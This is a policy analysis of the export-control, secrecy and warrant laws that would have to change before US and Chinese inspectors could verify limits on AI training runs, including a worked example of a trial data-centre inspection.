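Passing American statutes is the slowest of the legal changes. Congress passed the chemical weapons law 18 months after ratification, and inspectors first visited a private site 19 months later. Congress passed the law for the Additional Protocol on nuclear inspections almost 33 months after the Senate's consent, and the protocol took effect about two years after that. On a similar schedule, an AI agreement would take roughly three to five years to give inspectors routine access to private American data centres.

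Congress could pass an AI law much faster than it passed the chemical weapons law. Politics caused a large part of that delay, and the drafters of an AI law could copy whole sections from the 1998 and 2006 Acts. Congress could also pass the law before ratification, so that the United States wouldn't be in breach when the agreement took effect. The audit case doesn't show how long a new Chinese statute would take, because China didn't need one.

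### What published proposals say about the law

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest published draft, but it contains few of these provisions. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Any run above 10²² would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors who were on site and had checked the code. Sixteen H100 chips can reach the lower threshold in about a week, so inspectors would have many runs to review, and BIS could hardly license each visit separately.

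The draft protects secrets mainly by restricting what inspectors can take away. Agency staff could examine training data under supervision while the laboratory logged what they opened, but inspectors could not remove data or storage devices. Sensitive sites would use more automated checks and give foreigners less physical access.

But the agency could demand copies of a model, including the finished one, and would have to give everything it received to the US and Chinese governments. A separate article bars governments from accessing models they did not train unless the owner agrees. Negotiators would have to decide which clause prevails, because on one reading the Chinese government could receive an American laboratory's weights.

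The draft's articles on training, chips, research and inspections don't exempt anyone from export or secrecy law. Scher and colleagues discuss the rule on deemed exports as a way for governments to contain dangerous research. A government that took this advice would tighten the rule that obstructs foreign inspectors, making an exemption for inspections even more necessary.

Governments could not prosecute or imprison whistleblowers who reported violations in good faith, confidentiality agreements could not silence them, and other countries would offer them asylum. But these provisions probably wouldn't protect an engineer who truthfully tells inspectors that a training run was legal, because she has reported no violation. Her own government could also have an official supervise the interview.

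The draft also doesn't settle who pays damages for a leak, when an inspector who leaks information loses immunity, or what happens if an owner refuses entry. Each country would have to register its larger groups of AI chips within 120 days and open a suspected site within 24 hours of an approved request. The United States could not reliably meet the 24-hour deadline without a law on warrants. A council initially made up of the United States and China must approve requests by consensus, so either country could veto an inspection on its own territory.

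In his proposal for an International AI Agency, Belfield leaves the legal details open and recommends pilot projects to develop methods that don't reveal information by accident. He would also allow only countries with certified AI rules to import the most advanced chips. If certification required inspection laws, governments would have a reason to pass them early. This incentive would be stronger for countries that depend on foreign chips than for the United States.

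### One data centre in each country

Suppose the United States and China agree to let each other make one trial visit. American inspectors will go to a data centre in Guizhou, and Chinese inspectors will go to one in Arizona. Each data centre has 20,000 chips about as fast as an H100, and neither does any military work. The inspectors want to know whether anyone used the site in the past 90 days for a training run above 10²⁵ operations.

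The chips at each site had 43.2 million chip-hours available in that period. At 40 per cent of its peak speed, a chip performs about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, so a forbidden run would take about 7 million chip-hours, or 16 per cent of the total. If the main laboratory used 70 per cent of the hours and proves that all of this work was permitted, the other 30 per cent, which belongs to other customers, is still enough for a forbidden run. To rule one out, the inspectors would need records for nearly half of those remaining hours.

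In Arizona, the two governments would first sign a short agreement listing the types of records and data involved. That could bring the visit within the exemption in the US rule on bulk personal data. China would name five inspectors and their employers. BIS would check them for links to listed organisations and military intelligence, then issue a licence covering the training code and any confidential chip notes. The operator would have to agree to the visit, because officials would have no warrant procedure to use against it. The laboratory would tell its engineers in writing what they could discuss, so that their answers were authorised under the Economic Espionage Act.

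The other customers could be the biggest difficulty, because their contracts may forbid the operator from showing their records in a voluntary trial. The operator could ask for their consent or choose a site with only one customer.

The laboratory in Guizhou would want a written decision from the State Council binding the Commerce Ministry, the Cyberspace Administration, the secrecy authorities and the Ministry of State Security. The decision would list the records the inspectors could see and the engineers they could question. Chinese officials would probably review the records before handing them over and sit in on the interviews, as they do with audits. The American team should include nobody from BIS or the Defense Department. Washington would also have to promise not to use the records in export control cases.

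If all the procedures ran in parallel, both visits could take place about three months after the signing, which is roughly the time limit for processing an American licence application. The Chinese export licence and data assessment could take 45 working days each, and resolving a secrecy question could take another 20. If the Chinese procedures ran one after another, they would take 22 weeks.

During a visit, an inspector might ask for a file that nobody had listed in advance. Escorts could seal a copy in a box at the site, as chemical inspectors do with sensitive documents, and keep it there until officials decided whether to release it. The laboratory then couldn't alter the file in the meantime.

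This trial would need no new statute in either country, but only because the hosts are willing. It would also prove little about AI training in either country, since a laboratory could spread a forbidden run across several sites. A real agreement would have to include data centres whose owners don't want inspectors, and the American government would need a law to make those owners admit them.

### Would exemptions help spies?

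A legal exemption that lets inspectors read training code would also let a spy among them read it. This worry predates AI. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) found that negotiators of nuclear agreements faced pressure to protect state and commercial secrets while keeping inspections effective.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information. Their draft increases the risk because the United States and China would each receive everything the international agency collected, and each would run a separate verification effort that built on its intelligence agencies. An American laboratory would therefore have good reason to expect its files to reach Chinese military intelligence. BIS would have to exempt inspections from its rule on military-intelligence users, or negotiators would have to keep the records away from military intelligence agencies.

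Inspectors can learn whether a rule was broken without learning much else. Nuclear scientists built equipment that showed only whether an object passed or failed. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) describes a similar scheme for AI, in which data centres install hardware that can only do verification. A separate data centre that both sides have checked would then run the analysis without exposing the private data. Belfield mentions a simpler method, in which an auditor sends a mathematical challenge to random chips. A late response may mean the chip is being used for an undeclared run, but it doesn't reveal what the chip is computing.

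Such methods would reduce the information that exemptions had to cover, but they would create legal problems of their own. An American monitoring device installed in Guizhou is an export. Chinese engineers would want to open it to make sure it wasn't spying on them, and letting them see inside could release controlled technology. The exemption would therefore have to cover the equipment and its design as well as the inspectors' questions.

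The equipment also isn't ready. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that engineers could probably design and test one kind of secure monitoring processor in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. Shih and colleagues treat human oversight, technical proofs and trusted infrastructure as complementary, and note that some methods are much more mature than others. An early agreement would have to rely more on people, which would increase the risk of leaks.

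Better inspection equipment would do little to find data centres that a government never declared. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification*, an earlier system of nuclear inspections concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect secret ones. Whistleblowers may be the best source on hidden data centres, but they need to be able to speak freely. It would therefore make sense to write a broad legal exemption for reports of hidden chips and a narrow one for code and weights, which are valuable to a thief.

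### Is the law the real obstacle?

One view is that the law hardly matters, because a government that wants inspections can license them. A lot of evidence supports this. China opened its audit papers without a new statute once refusal became damaging. Congress gave the president power to share nuclear weapons secrets with Russia in 1994, but the talks still collapsed the next year. Scher and Thiergart argue that access to data centres can often substitute for technology that doesn't exist yet, if governments have enough political will. Baker and colleagues add that a severe shock can produce quick cooperation even between rivals, as the Cuban missile crisis did.

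Current diplomacy also fits this view. The Associated Press reported that the United States and China planned an AI dialogue for November, which the White House called the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Neither government has announced plans for inspections, so export law isn't yet blocking anything they have agreed to do.

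The opposing view is that officials can withdraw permission too easily. Section 740.2 lets BIS suspend or revoke any licence exception without notice to protect national security or foreign policy interests, and stop a transaction already under way. China can withdraw its consent to audits just as freely. A government could therefore admit inspectors while it had nothing to hide, then cite a legal problem to keep them out just before it started a forbidden training run.

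Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself. That would discourage governments from using their laws as an excuse, but it would also punish a government whose laws really did prevent an inspection. Such a government would have to change its laws before signing.

Employees, especially in China, also have reason to want the law changed. What an American engineer disclosed under a BIS licence stays lawful even if BIS later revokes the licence. A Chinese engineer has less certainty, because officials may decide after an investigation has begun that something was secret. A written approval would help her, but she would be relying on the same government to honour it. If she doubts that it will, she will tell the inspectors as little as she can, and they may never find out what she left out.

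The two problems are also harder to separate than either view suggests. War on the Rocks attributes the failure of the biological weapons protocol partly to disputes over commercial confidentiality and export controls, so arguments about these laws can destroy political support. Something similar may be happening with AI. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reported that chip export controls were kept out of the September talks. Negotiators can't agree on an exemption from the controls while they are unable to discuss them. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* lists the controls, along with China's access to American models, among the issues the dialogue still has to address.

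The first view is right about a single visit, since the governments could arrange the Arizona and Guizhou inspections within months if they wanted to. The second is more convincing for an agreement that has to last several years, because repealing a law takes time and happens in public, whereas BIS can quickly stop an inspection with a confidential letter. Statutes still don't make access permanent. Congress can repeal them, and the 1998 chemical law even gave the president a right to refuse inspections.

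The governments could run trial visits under licences before legislators pass the statutes, starting with chip counts and power records, which need the fewest permissions. They should leave copies of model weights until last, because they can't recover a copy by changing the law later.
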